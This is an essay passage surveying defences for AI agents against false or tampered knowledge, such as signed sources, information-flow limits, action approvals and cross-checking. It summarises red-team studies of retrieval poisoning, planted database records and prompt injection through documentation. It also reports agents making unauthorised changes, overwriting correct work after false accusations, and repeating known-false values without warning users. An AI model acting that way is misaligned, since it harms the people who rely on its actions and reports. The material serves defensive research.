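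The content checks are probably less effective than the table suggests. They work on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and changing $15,000 to $65,000 hardly alters what a tax document is about. A later version of RAGShield reports that on 2,742 passages from the US tax authority, attacks that changed figures got past embedding-based defences 82% of the time. A company facing an attack like the one on the refund page would therefore need signatures more than the first test suggests.

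The first test also included an attack that closely resembles the altered refund page. An insider changed one number in each of 20 documents already in the collection, and the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time against the full system. RAGShield had checked those documents when they entered the collection and didn't check them again. Patil recommends storing each document's hash and checking it regularly, which should expose any such edit.

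*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a similar filter in a question-answering system for building regulations. The filter excluded any document whose hash was missing from an approved list. It was the most effective layer of defense in the study and blocked every false passage that came straight from a document's text. However, the system also extracts short descriptions of the things and relationships in each document when it builds its index. The filter didn't cover these descriptions, and every attack that still succeeded came through them. An agent that reads text derived from a document therefore needs a record of where that text came from, as well as a hash of the document.

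### Genuine messages in the wrong hands

The Australian refund page is validly signed, unaltered and up to date, but the agent in Ohio shouldn't use it. Cryptographers have known about a version of this problem for decades. Davis (2001) calls it "surreptitious forwarding" in *Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS, PEM, PGP, and XML*. Alice signs a message cancelling a deal with Bob, then encrypts it for him. Bob decrypts it and re-encrypts the signed text for Charlie, Alice's next business partner. Because the text is unaltered, Charlie finds that Alice's signature is valid and concludes that she has cancelled her deal with him.

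Abadi and Needham (1996), in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, found the same flaw in a published protocol by Denning and Sacco. In that protocol, A sends B a secret key *K* for their conversation, together with the time *T*, and signs both. B can pass the signed part on to C, who will take *K* for a key shared with A. C may then use it to encrypt secrets for A that B can read. The repair is to include both names in what A signs:

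{*K*, *T*} signed by A becomes {A, B, *K*, *T*} signed by A

C would now see that the message was for B. Abadi and Needham derive the repair from a general rule, "Every message should say what it means". They mean that a recipient shouldn't have to infer any of the meaning from context. The Australian policy breaks this rule if its text reads "Refunds up to $500 need no approval" and only its place on the Australian website shows which customers it covers. If a search index copies the sentence without its surroundings, the agent can no longer tell which customers the policy covers.

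Designers have often left out the recipient's name, although including it is easy. Davis reports that I'Anson and Mitchell published a correct fix for one standard in 1990, which had the sender sign the recipient's name. Their explanation wrongly implied that the fix worked because the sender signed before encrypting. Later e-mail standards adopted that order but omitted the name, so they kept the flaw.

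The 2015 standard for JSON Web Tokens, a common web format for passing on proof of a login, includes an "aud" field for the intended audience. A service must reject a token whose "aud" field does not name that service, but issuers may leave the field out.

The three agent designs differ in whether their signatures limit where or by whom a message can be used. Rajagopalan and Rao include the context's identifier in each prompt's signature, so a prompt from one session fails in another. In MCPS, a server signs four items, none of which identifies the agent the answer is meant for. Sharif offers an optional fifth item that ties the message to one connection. Tool definitions also have an optional field for the author's address, which would show that a tool is on someone else's server. RAGShield's signature covers the document, its source and the time, but not who should use it.

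Even a signed audience field would help only if its author had thought of the right distinction. The writer of the Australian policy might restrict it to "customer support agents", which would be accurate but wouldn't stop support agents in Ohio from applying it.

### The four causes of the refund

Earlier, the $350 refund had four possible causes. The table shows how each design would deal with them as published:

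| Cause | Authenticated context | MCPS | RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is out of date | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Somebody altered the page | Catches changes made after the agent read it | Catches changes made between server and agent | Catches changes if it checks stored hashes again |
| The page is for Australia | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The server is a look-alike | Catches it if the company's registry omits the outsider | Catches it if no trusted authority has vouched for the outsider | Catches it if the page must enter the index with a valid signature |

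All three miss the two causes that need no attacker, because their designers were guarding against forgery, alteration and replay. The sequence numbers and time limits only check that a message is fresh, and a fresh message can still contain last year's policy. To catch the old policy and the Australian one, a company would still need the signed expiry date and region mentioned earlier. ContextNest addresses the expiry of documents.

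### Objections and replies

A signature shows where a statement came from, not whether it is true. If an employee types 500 instead of 200 and the company signs the page, every check succeeds. Sharif warns developers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe, because a malicious operator can sign a malicious tool.

Supporters can reply that signatures were never meant to remove the need for trust. In a passage quoted in a 2015 blog post on *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, Abadi and Needham write that A trusts B for some purpose if A's security could suffer when B misbehaves, and that A usually can't verify B's good behavior. By this definition, an agent that reads an unsigned policy page trusts everyone who can edit the page or alter it in transit. If the page is signed, the agent trusts whoever holds the key. The gain is substantial if few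 people hold the key, but smaller if the publishing software automatically signs whatever an employee saves.

The people who remain include insiders, against whom signatures alone did nothing in Patil's test. The usual reply is that the signature at least helps to identify the culprit. Patil builds this into a formula for the strength of a defence,

*P*(defence) = *D* + (1 − *D*) × *P*(forensic)

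where *D* is the chance that content checks stop an attack and *P*(forensic) the chance that investigators later trace it. Suppose the checks stop half of all attacks and investigators trace 90% of the others. The formula gives 95%, although half of the attacks have succeeded. Fear of discovery may deter some insiders, but it won't deter one who has stolen a colleague's key, and treating a traced attack as a prevented one hides the damage.

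Keys also bring work and new ways to fail. Somebody has to issue them, store them safely, replace them and cancel stolen ones. An attacker who obtains the signing key of a Trust Authority can issue passports to anyone, which Sharif calls "catastrophic". At the highest trust level, an agent must also reject a passport whenever it can't check whether the authority has cancelled it, so a long outage of the one service that provides this check could stop the agent's work. Sharif replies that websites face the same risks with their security certificates and that the remedies are well understood. This is persuasive for a company that already manages certificates, but it helps less with a policy that fifteen people edit, where the hard part is deciding who may sign.

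The most practical objection is that most knowledge, including customer complaints and most web pages, has no signature. Patil concedes that the infrastructure mostly doesn't exist even for government documents, although the Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register. New documents are a particular problem because, as *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* points out, a filter based on approved hashes can't distinguish a false new document from a genuine amendment that nobody has registered yet, and amendments are what users of regulations most need.

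Both Sharif and Patil respond by proposing gradual adoption. Servers without MCPS continue to work at the lowest trust level. RAGShield's plan for documents without full signatures caps the trust score at 0.5 if the system has only verified the web address, at 0.6 if it has also stored a hash, and at 0.8 if it has compared the document with several official sources. Patil argues that partial signing gives proportionate protection. If a fraction *p* of the documents have valid signatures, an outsider's success rate should be at most (1 − *p*) times what it was. With 90% signed, a rate of 13% would fall to at most 1.3%.

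The proof assumes that an attacker's success falls in proportion to the share of unsigned documents, but there is good reason to doubt this. Patil cites an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, that succeeded more than 90% of the time with only five false texts among millions. If a tenth of a collection is unsigned and an agent gives it the same weight as the rest, an attacker may need to plant only a few pages there.

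A company can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring signatures only where a false statement would do serious harm. It can't make customers sign their complaints, but it can sign its own refund policy and have the agent ignore any refund limit stated elsewhere. Patil proposes a version of this with a minimum trust score that depends on the question: 0.8 for legal and medical matters, 0.6 for financial ones and 0.3 for procedures. An agent deciding a refund would then ignore an unsigned page with a score of 0.1.

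## The case for limiting what unverified knowledge can decide

Most of what a support agent reads is unsigned. On a third view, nobody needs to certify it, because the company that runs the agent decides in advance which decisions each source may influence and enforces those limits with ordinary software. The agent can then learn from a complaint that a lamp arrived broken, but the complaint can't set the refund limit.

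*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) states the principle as "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." In the paper, authority comes from the user's task, the organisation's policy or someone's explicit consent. A web page may contain a suggestion to send a report to some address, but that doesn't make the address permitted, however sensible the suggestion sounds.

This view is attractive because the limits work even when nobody knows whether a text is true. The company only needs to label the text by how it arrived or, as *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes, by a verified signature. An honest complaint and a forged one get the same treatment, so a forger gains nothing by being more persuasive. When Qin and colleagues put a guard between an agent and its tools to check each action before it ran, the share of 91 attacks that succeeded against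 Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 36.3% to 5.5%.

### Integrity levels and information flow

The idea goes back to about 1977, when Kenneth Biba set out his integrity model in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computer security had mostly dealt with who may read secrets, but Biba asked who may change information that others rely on. One of his examples is a database of interstate roads. Almost anyone may read it, and many unimportant programs do, but very few may change it because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency.

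Biba gives every program *s* and every file *o* an integrity level *i*. Under his "strict integrity" policy,

*s* may read *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*)

*s* may change *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*)

Together these rules stop low-level information from reaching a high-level file, even through a chain of programs. They would also make a support agent useless, because an agent with a high enough level to pay refunds couldn't read a complaint. Another of Biba's policies, the "low-water mark", lets a program read anything but then lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The agent could read the complaint but could then no longer pay the refund. Biba concedes in the MITRE report that a program can make itself unable to do its work in this way, and that the only recovery is to restart it.

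Dorothy Denning gave such rules a general mathematical form in 1976. In the model that Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, describes, every piece of information belongs to a class, a relation states which classes may flow into which others, and an operator gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. This approach is called *information-flow control*. Work on agents often uses just two classes, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), as in *Flowsh* (2026). Anything that combines the two counts as untrusted:

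T ⊔ U = U

Before a tool runs, software checks the labels on the values the agent is passing to it. The software also checks the label on the agent's *context*, which is everything the model had read when it chose the action.

The refund case shows why the second check matters. Denning distinguishes explicit flows, where a program copies information from one place to another, from implicit ones. The statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0" never copies *a* into *b*, but the final value of *b* can reveal whether *a* was zero. Similarly, the $350 and the customer's account both come from the order system. The false policy page determines only whether the payment goes ahead, so software that checked only the values in the payment would find nothing wrong.

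If the context's label counts, though, reading one complaint is enough to block the agent, as under Biba's low-water mark. A common way around this, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), is to use two models. One plans the task and never sees untrusted text. The other reads the text and extracts values, which the planner can pass to tools without seeing them. The systems CaMeL and FIDES work this way.

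### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu and colleagues compare an agent to a compiler, which must preserve a program's meaning when translating it into machine code. An agent translates a user's request into actions, and it should have *intent-to-execution integrity*, meaning that those actions faithfully reflect what the user wanted. Three of their conditions concern what the agent reads.

*Instruction integrity* requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. An agent violates this condition if a user asks it to summarize an email and it follows instructions in the email to forward the user's files to a stranger. Users can still delegate, for example by asking the agent to follow the instructions in a recipe.

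*Data flow integrity* restricts where data may go. Suppose a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate, but text planted in a log file makes the agent include the program's passwords in the report. The user asked for the email but didn't ask for it to contain passwords.

*Judgment integrity*, described earlier, requires that irrelevant material not change a decision. A shopping agent violates it when planted product reviews sway its choice, even if the reviews contain no instructions. A fourth condition, *tool integrity*, covers tools with undisclosed functions.

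Qu and colleagues checked eleven defences against these conditions. They credit CaMeL with fully enforcing the first two, because it derives its sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone and tracks where data goes. None of the eleven fully enforces judgment integrity. A planner can work without seeing an untrusted email, but an agent that reviews a paper has to read it, since the paper is the evidence.

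### Choosing between two actions

Strict separation also limits what an agent can do when its next step depends on something it has just read. In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to keep the distinction between sources without hiding anything from the agent. Their controller acts after the agent proposes an action but before the action runs.

PROVISO divides what the agent has observed into two groups. Trusted observations, *K*, come from the user and from whoever deployed the agent. External observations, *G*, include documents, web pages and tool results, along with anything the agent wrote after reading them. An action is admissible if *K* authorises the operation and its target, while the other values may come from either group. In the paper's example, the user names account B as the recipient of a payment, but the invoice contains a line redirecting the money to account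 C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but not the recipient.

The controller then compares the proposed action, *P*₀, with an alternative, *P*₁, which may be a refusal or another way to continue. Here *P*₀ pays C and *P*₁ pays B. A small neural network receives the text with a tag for each part's role (*K*, *G*, *P*₀ or *P*₁) and goes through it twice. The first pass might find that the recipient differs from the user's, and the second might find where the wrong one came from. The network estimates a value *V* for each action, based on whether the result would be both safe and useful, and the controller picks

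*a*\* = the action *a* with the highest *V*(*a*) − *τ*ₐ

where the offsets *τ* set how much evidence it needs before it overrules the agent.

Yan and colleagues tested PROVISO on four tasks. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses threats or raises false alarms.

| Task | PROVISO | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious add-ons | F1 of 85.8 | F1 of 72.0 |
| Detecting unsafe tool calls | F1 of 99.1 | F1 of 92.1 |
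| Refusing harmful requests | Harm score of 0; completed all 80 harmless tasks | Harm score of 2.65; completed 35 of 80 |
| Resisting planted instructions | 0.28% of attacks succeeded; completed 85.4% of tasks under attack | 3.46% succeeded; completed 83.4% |

On the last task, another rival let slightly fewer attacks through (0.20%) but completed only 81.3% of tasks under attack.

These results are strong, but they don't show that the rule about *K* and *G* was responsible for all of them. PROVISO learns from examples with known outcomes instead of applying the rule as a fixed procedure, so its decisions are likely to be right but not guaranteed. Source tags alone were not enough either, since a simpler network of the same size, given the same text and tags, reached an F1 of only 48.6 on malicious add-ons. In the test with planted instructions, the external text was part of the candidate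 actions and had no separate *G* tag. Yan and colleagues also trained a separate version for each benchmark and didn't test attacks designed to defeat PROVISO.

### How models respond to source labels

An easier option would be to label the sources in the prompt and rely on the model to respect the labels. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such labels. They used 450 tasks that each require a single next action, and examined three parts of that action separately: the choice of tool and two of the values passed to the tool.

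In one task, the correct action was to exchange some items, and the prompt already contained enough evidence to choose it. Liao and colleagues added one statement that either supported the correct action (the customer wants an exchange) or competed with it (cancel the order instead). Each statement came in two versions, one with its source marked as trusted and current and the other with its source marked as untrusted and external. Everything else stayed the same, including the statement's wording and position, the task, and the policy on which sources count.

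Across five models, switching the marker from trusted to untrusted changed the action in 5.4% of competing cases and 1.7% of supporting cases. These figures measure how often the marker made a difference, not how often the models were wrong. A model would score zero if it ignored every marker, or if it always chose correctly whatever the added statement. In competing cases, the switch corrected a wrong action 4.0% of the time and made a correct one wrong 1.2% of the time.

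The error rates show more clearly that untrusted statements still influenced the models. Without an added statement, the models were wrong 6.7% of the time. A competing statement raised this to 12.2% when marked "trusted" and to 9.5% when marked "untrusted". The "untrusted" marker therefore prevented about half of the extra errors, when ideally it would have prevented them all.

The prompts in these comparisons included an explicit policy on which sources the model may rely on. Without it, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement was 14.9% instead of 9.5%. The benefit varied widely between models. One Mistral model's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite didn't improve.

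A correct answer can also hide a dependence on the wrong source. In a baggage task, the user's current request was for two bags, but an outdated preference was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the current request, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of such comparisons.

Liao and colleagues deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting material, so the rates don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The marker was text in a prompt, whereas a working agent would learn the source from the search tool or memory that supplied the information. The five models are also well behind today's leading ones, which may respect labels better. But a company that wants a firm limit on payments can't rely on a model that follows it only most of the time. Qin and colleagues found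 that putting their policy in the prompt helped only modestly compared with enforcing it in software.

### Fresh evidence for a single action

For the most serious actions, some researchers would go further and not let anything the agent has read authorise them. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, models this rule on human institutions. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each confirmed by a different authority, but nobody audits the doctor's reasoning first.

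Under this proposal, the agent can plan freely but can't carry out certain actions itself. It declares its intended action, and a central hub issues a random identifier for that request. The agent then asks independent services to confirm the required facts. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't use the answer for another action or after it expires. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. The rule for releasing new software, for instance, might require that the tests passed, at least two people approved the code and a security scan found no serious flaws. If any confirmation is missing or has expired, the hub blocks the action.

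For the refund, one service would confirm the order and another would confirm the current limit. If the second returned "$200", the hub would block the $350 payment, regardless of what the agent had read. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept but reports no trial of it.

An expiry time shortens the gap between a check and the action that relies on it, but doesn't close it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) closes the gap by combining the check and the permanent change in one indivisible step. That step requires a single approval that covers exactly this action, is still in force, and rests on facts that still hold.

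Checking separately for a live approval and a current version isn't enough. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and the manager approves the change for that version but then withdraws the second approval. Both checks will pass, because the approval for version 7 is still live and version 8 is current, even though no live approval covers version 8.

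Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. In 36 runs per model, an approval or a fact behind it changed partway through the task. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a timely notice, the counts fell to one and zero. When the service itself did the check, no unauthorised change went through, as its design ensures.

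### When a permitted source is wrong

An agent can obey all of these limits and still act on a false value. *Trident* (2026), a design that labels data by source, has a payment rule that accepts an untrusted amount from an invoice if it is below a cap. Suppose a supplier is owed $400, the invoice lists $4,000 and the cap is $5,000. The agent would overpay by $3,600 without breaking any rule, because the user chose the recipient, the amount is allowed to come from the invoice, and $4,000 is below the cap.

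PROVISO's rule would also admit this payment, because an external source may supply the amount. Intent-to-execution integrity doesn't exclude it either, since the invoice contains no unauthorised instruction, no data goes anywhere forbidden, and the amount is relevant to the decision. Biba lists "the supplying of false data" among the threats to a system, but his integrity levels only keep out suppliers whose level is too low. A company that lets only its own policy index set refund limits has the same problem if somebody alters a page in that index.

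The best reply is that limits can reduce the damage from an error even when they don't detect it. The false invoice couldn't make the agent pay a stranger or pay more than $5,000 at once. For actions that can't be undone, the company can also require fresh confirmation from a second source. If the purchasing system has to confirm the order before any payment, it will report an order for $400, and the payment will fail. A false payment would then go through only if an attack or accident corrupted two records instead of one.

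This reply is convincing where a second, independent record exists. If the service that confirms the refund limit reads it from the same altered page, the company gets a new signature on the same wrong limit. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub depends on the services being right, and Santos-Grueiro's check covers only the facts that somebody thought to list. For many facts, such as whether a customer's lamp arrived broken, the company may have no second record.

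### The cost in blocked work

Tighter limits also stop legitimate work. Lowering the payment cap to $500 would block the false invoice, but also every genuine one for $800. In Qin and colleagues' test on the existing DTAP-150 benchmark, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 76.0% of the harmless tasks with their guard, compared with 52.0% and 42.0% with two rival guards. Agents also fail tasks without a guard, so the guards didn't cause every failure, but the gap between them shows how much legitimate work a poorly chosen limit can block.

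Missing labels add to the problem, because a cautious system has to treat unlabelled information as untrusted. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of a filter on agents' stored memories. The filter blocked 11.3% of legitimate work when 10% of the source labels were missing, and 18.6% when 20% were missing. No attack succeeded in either case. Labels can easily go missing, for instance when a model summarises its memory.

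Fresh checks can add less overhead. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the service refused no writes when nothing had changed, and the check added less than a millisecond. Refusals were more disruptive. In 42 runs per model, the agent could have fixed the problem and finished with proper authority, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 30 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16.

Information-flow control has a standard exception for such cases, called *endorsement*. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains, it lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, a clerk might compare the $800 invoice with the purchase order and release the payment. The company has to endorse enough for its agents to do their work, but not so much that the limits stop protecting it. The label shows only that the invoice came from outside, so whoever endorses it has to check the amount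 some other way.

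## The case for agents that check what they read

A fourth view is that an agent should treat what it reads as a claim to check, as a clerk checks an invoice against the purchase order. It should look for a second source, notice contradictions, and tell a person when something doesn't fit.

An agent often can't tell whether a page is true from the page alone, but it may be able to by comparing the page with other sources. This could catch errors that pass every signature check and source rule, such as a mistyped limit of $500 on a signed refund page. An agent that also opens the staff handbook, or the March announcement of the new limit, will find $200 there. It could also expose an old page or the Australian one in the same way. The company doesn't need to issue keys or label its sources first.

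### Fact-checking before acting

In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that agents should borrow the methods of human fact-checkers. People are poor at detecting lies from wording alone, so careful readers look for other evidence and find out who wrote the text. Schlichtkrull divides this process into five steps for agents. In the refund case, the agent would decide that the limit matters enough to check, search for other statements of it, find out who maintains the page, weigh the evidence, and explain what it relied on. Choosing which claims to check saves the time and money that extra searches would take.

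To test the idea, Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios in which a research agent must decide whether to include a misleading document it has found, such as an appeal from a fake charity, in a summary for the user. The 19 models included it about 88% of the time on average. Schlichtkrull then gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. GPT-4.1 included 90.0% of the documents with no help, 45.0% with the refutation, 25.0% with the note and 6.7% with both. The worst model included 31.7% with both.

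So models can use a good fact-check when they are given one. The agents didn't have to find it themselves, which is harder. Schlichtkrull puts the accuracy of the best fact-checking systems on real claims at 60 to 65%. All 60 documents were misleading, so a model could have scored perfectly by rejecting everything with a warning attached. Larger models didn't do reliably better either. In several families the smaller models let fewer documents through, which is a reason not to assume that the next model will have this skill.

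### A false record in a code database

Earlier research on tampered knowledge dealt mainly with document search. PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., 2024) planted false passages so that a similarity search would return them. Agents now also query databases directly and get an exact record, with no ranking of passages for anyone to manipulate or inspect.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied a database of this kind, a graph of about 42 million nodes that describes a company's software. It lists functions, the calls between them, and the packages each project uses. Coding agents query it through MCP. In five scenarios, the researchers added three to six false nodes to the working database and removed them afterwards. One set showed user input passing through a function that makes it safe before it reaches a database, but the code contains no such function. Before the change, an agent reported that it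 couldn't confirm any such protection. Afterwards, it concluded that the code appeared to be protected against SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input runs as a database command.

To compare models, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues replaced the big graph with a tool that always returned the same false records. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 times each and asked directly whether the code prevented SQL injection. One of the 270 trials timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269. The results were consistent when the tool queried a live database instead. In a scenario with a fake software package, the models accepted the false information in all 270 trials.

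The perfect score depends slightly on how the researchers classified the answers. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers contained caveats, and the raters first marked them as mixed. The researchers then counted them as acceptances because each still concluded that the protection was there. If they are left as mixed, the model's acceptance rate drops to 80% and the total falls to 263 of 269. Counting them as acceptances seems fair, since general advice after a "yes" wouldn't lead a developer to suspect the database.

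The wording of the question matters much more. When the researchers asked three of the models to analyse the function's security, without requesting a verdict, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models mostly hedged, so the lower rates don't show that they had found the false record. An agent that has to approve code or pay a refund must eventually decide, so the direct question is probably closer to the point where an agent does harm. But the 100% figure doesn't measure how often agents believe false data in general.

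GPT-5.1's response also depended on how the data arrived. It rejected the false claim in every trial when the records appeared as text in the prompt, and accepted it in every trial when a tool returned the same records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted it almost every time either way. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap for arithmetic. Six models repeated wrong numbers 40.2% of the time when a code tool returned them, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied them. They found hardly any gap with web search results. A company that tests its agent by pasting false data into a prompt may therefore conclude that the agent is safer than it is.

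The models did reject some false records. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested three models on this point. None accepted a record with an obviously suspicious name, and acceptance was between 0 and 20% when the database recommended visibly insecure code. In those cases, something in the content looked wrong, whereas a refund limit of $500 looks normal.

### Old and new versions side by side

One check is to compare a record with its earlier version. This helped when somebody had added a record, because the function wasn't in the earlier version of the database, but not when somebody had edited an existing record.

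In that test, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues changed the properties of a genuine function so that it appeared to have passed a security review. Three models accepted the change in every valid trial when they saw only the current version, and in 96.6 to 100% of trials when they saw both versions. Programmers fix insecure functions all the time, so a change from "not reviewed" to "reviewed" looks like ordinary progress. An agent that saw a refund limit go from $200 to $500 would likewise have no particular reason to suspect tampering, since companies sometimes raise their limits.

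### Which defences worked

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also tried several defences against the added records:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Read-only access to the database | Nobody can alter the data through the agents' connection |
| A second tool that searches the source code | Unquestioning acceptance fell from 100% to between 0 and 25% |
| A system prompt telling the agent to verify tool results | No measurable effect |
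| A follow-up question about whether someone had planted the specific record | Agents caught the false record in 97 to 100% of trials |
| A follow-up question asking for general doubt | Agents raised the alarm in 73 to 100% of trials, and equally often when the data was true |

Read-only access is the easiest of these to set up and works the same for every model, but it doesn't make the agent check what it reads. Bad data can also still get in by other routes, such as through the program that fills the database.

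The trials with the second tool provide the best evidence for the fourth view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never simply accepted the database's claim once they could also search the code, and GPT-5-mini did so in two of eight valid trials. Most often, the agents reported the contradiction and recommended an investigation, as a careful employee would. The percentages are rough because each model had only ten trials, but a drop from 100% is too large to be chance.

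It was also an easy test. The search returned a clear "not found", and the source code is what the database describes. In a related trial, the agent had only work records to compare, and these didn't mention the supposed protection. It reasoned, sensibly, that such records don't include every code change, and kept its conclusion. Similarly, a handbook's silence about a refund limit wouldn't prove the limit false, so an agent needs a second source that would contain the fact if it were true.

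General doubt failed for a reason that a little probability makes clear. An alarm changes the odds that a record is false by this rule:

odds after alarm = odds before × *P*(alarm | false record) / *P*(alarm | true record)

Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the alarm 73.3% of the time whether the data was false or true, so the ratio is 1 and the alarm doesn't help tell the two apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised it every time in both cases. Asking about a specific record worked far better, but whoever asks must already suspect that record. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues regard automatically identifying what to suspect as an open problem.

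### Tests on newer models

The nine models are no longer among the leading ones. In the closest test on later models, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 altered search results for 90 questions. The models repeated the false value in 49 to 59% of the cases where they received it. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the false value 33 to 40% of the time. These four models did somewhat better than the average of the 14 older or smaller ones, but the comparison is loose because the four answered fewer questions.

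Models also often passed on errors they had noticed. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning two Qwen models wrote in runs where the models had repeated a wrong number from the code tool. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96% of these runs and contained the correct number in 64 to 73%. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated altered content included a warning to the user.

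Instructions helped a little here, though they had no effect in the database study. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the rate at which the models repeated false search results fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, and their accuracy when results were correct stayed at 94.2%. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge lowered the rate further, to 67.6%, but accuracy when results were correct fell to 90.9%. This is a milder form of the false-alarm problem, since a model that distrusts its tools more will also reject some true information.

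*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found a similar weakness in 14 models, including Claude Opus 5. In its tests, a user falsely accused an agent of making a mistake in correct work. The agents damaged the work in up to 60% of runs, depending on the model. Stronger models often did so after finding evidence that the work was right. The false input was an accusation rather than a document, and agents may defer more to a user than to a web page. Still, the agents that found this evidence had done the checking that the fourth view requires, and then acted against the result.

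### Altered documentation for coding agents

Programmers now let agents look up how to use outside services, such as a payment processor, in collections of documentation made for them. Andrew Ng launched one such collection, Context Hub, as an open-source project to which anyone can propose documents. In March 2026 Mickey Shmueli tested what happens when one of its documents is false, and described the results in LAP Blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. The altered documents called for a software package that doesn't exist. Shmueli served them from a local copy and never published them.

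Three Claude models, from the smallest (Haiku) to the largest (Opus), each did 80 runs:

| Model | Put the package in the project's code | Put it in the project's guidelines for agents | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 | 71 | 0 |
| Sonnet | 35 | 46 | 38 |
| Opus | 0 | 15 | 39 |

In some runs, Sonnet warned about the package and added it anyway. Opus kept it out of the code but sometimes wrote it into the guidelines, which other developers' agents read in later sessions.

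These numbers call for some caution because Shmueli develops a competing product and the prompts told the agents to follow the documentation. The documents also contained an instruction to edit the guidelines, so the test mixes false facts with prompt injection. Even so, the differences between the models are large, and they favour the fourth view more than Schlichtkrull's results do, because the most capable model was the only one that never put the package into the code.

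Context7, a similar service run by Upstash, had a flaw that researchers at Noma Labs named ContextCrush. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, the service had more than eight million downloads, and the flaw was in a feature that lets a software library's maintainers add rules for agents. LAP Blog dates Upstash's fix to 23 February 2026. An agent that made a routine request for documentation could leak passwords or delete files, according to *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) gives 18 August as the record's publication date and version 2.1.2 as the last affected version.

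The Context7 flaw made prompt injection possible, though the record reports no actual attack. The developer had chosen the service as a source of reliable information, so an agent that checks only sources it finds suspicious would probably not have checked this one.

### The right fact from the wrong source

An agent can also get a fact right but misreport where it came from. Suppose a customer writes in a complaint that the refund limit is $200, and the agent writes "according to our refund policy, the limit is $200" without opening the policy. The limit is correct, but a supervisor who reads the sentence will think the agent checked the policy.

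*ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program to catch answers that cite the wrong source. In its example, an answer cites a patient's chart for the claim that a drug reduced deaths. The chart doesn't mention the claim, which appears in a research abstract that the agent also read. A checker that pools everything the agent read will find support for the claim and approve the answer.

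ProvenanceGuard keeps the sources apart. It splits the answer into single claims and, for each claim, selects the source whose content is most similar:

*ŝ* = the source *s* with the highest cos(*q*, *r*ₛ)

Here *q* is the embedding of the claim, *r*ₛ is the average embedding of the passages from source *s*, and cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction. A language model then checks whether that source supports the claim, and a classifier combines the result with other signals, such as whether the numbers match. Finally, the program compares the selected source with the one the answer names or implies, and blocks the answer if they don't match or the support is too weak.

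On 361 claims from medical agents, ProvenanceGuard blocked 99.3% of the claims it should have blocked, though about a third of its blocks were mistaken. It picked the correct source for 85.8% of the claims that had one, but only 50.3% of the time on a harder set with many similar documents, such as charts of different patients. It also caught all 50 errors that Alvarez and colleagues introduced by swapping the stated source, but how often agents make this mistake on their own is still unknown.

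A program like this helps a person see what an answer is based on, but it isn't meant to establish that the source is right, as Alvarez and colleagues point out. If somebody has altered the refund page and the agent correctly cites it for a limit of $500, the answer should pass, because the page supports the claim.

### When the second source copies the first

Cross-checking works because two independent sources are unlikely to contain the same error. If each is wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). If one is a copy of the other, both are wrong in 5% of cases, and reading the second makes the agent more confident but no more accurate.

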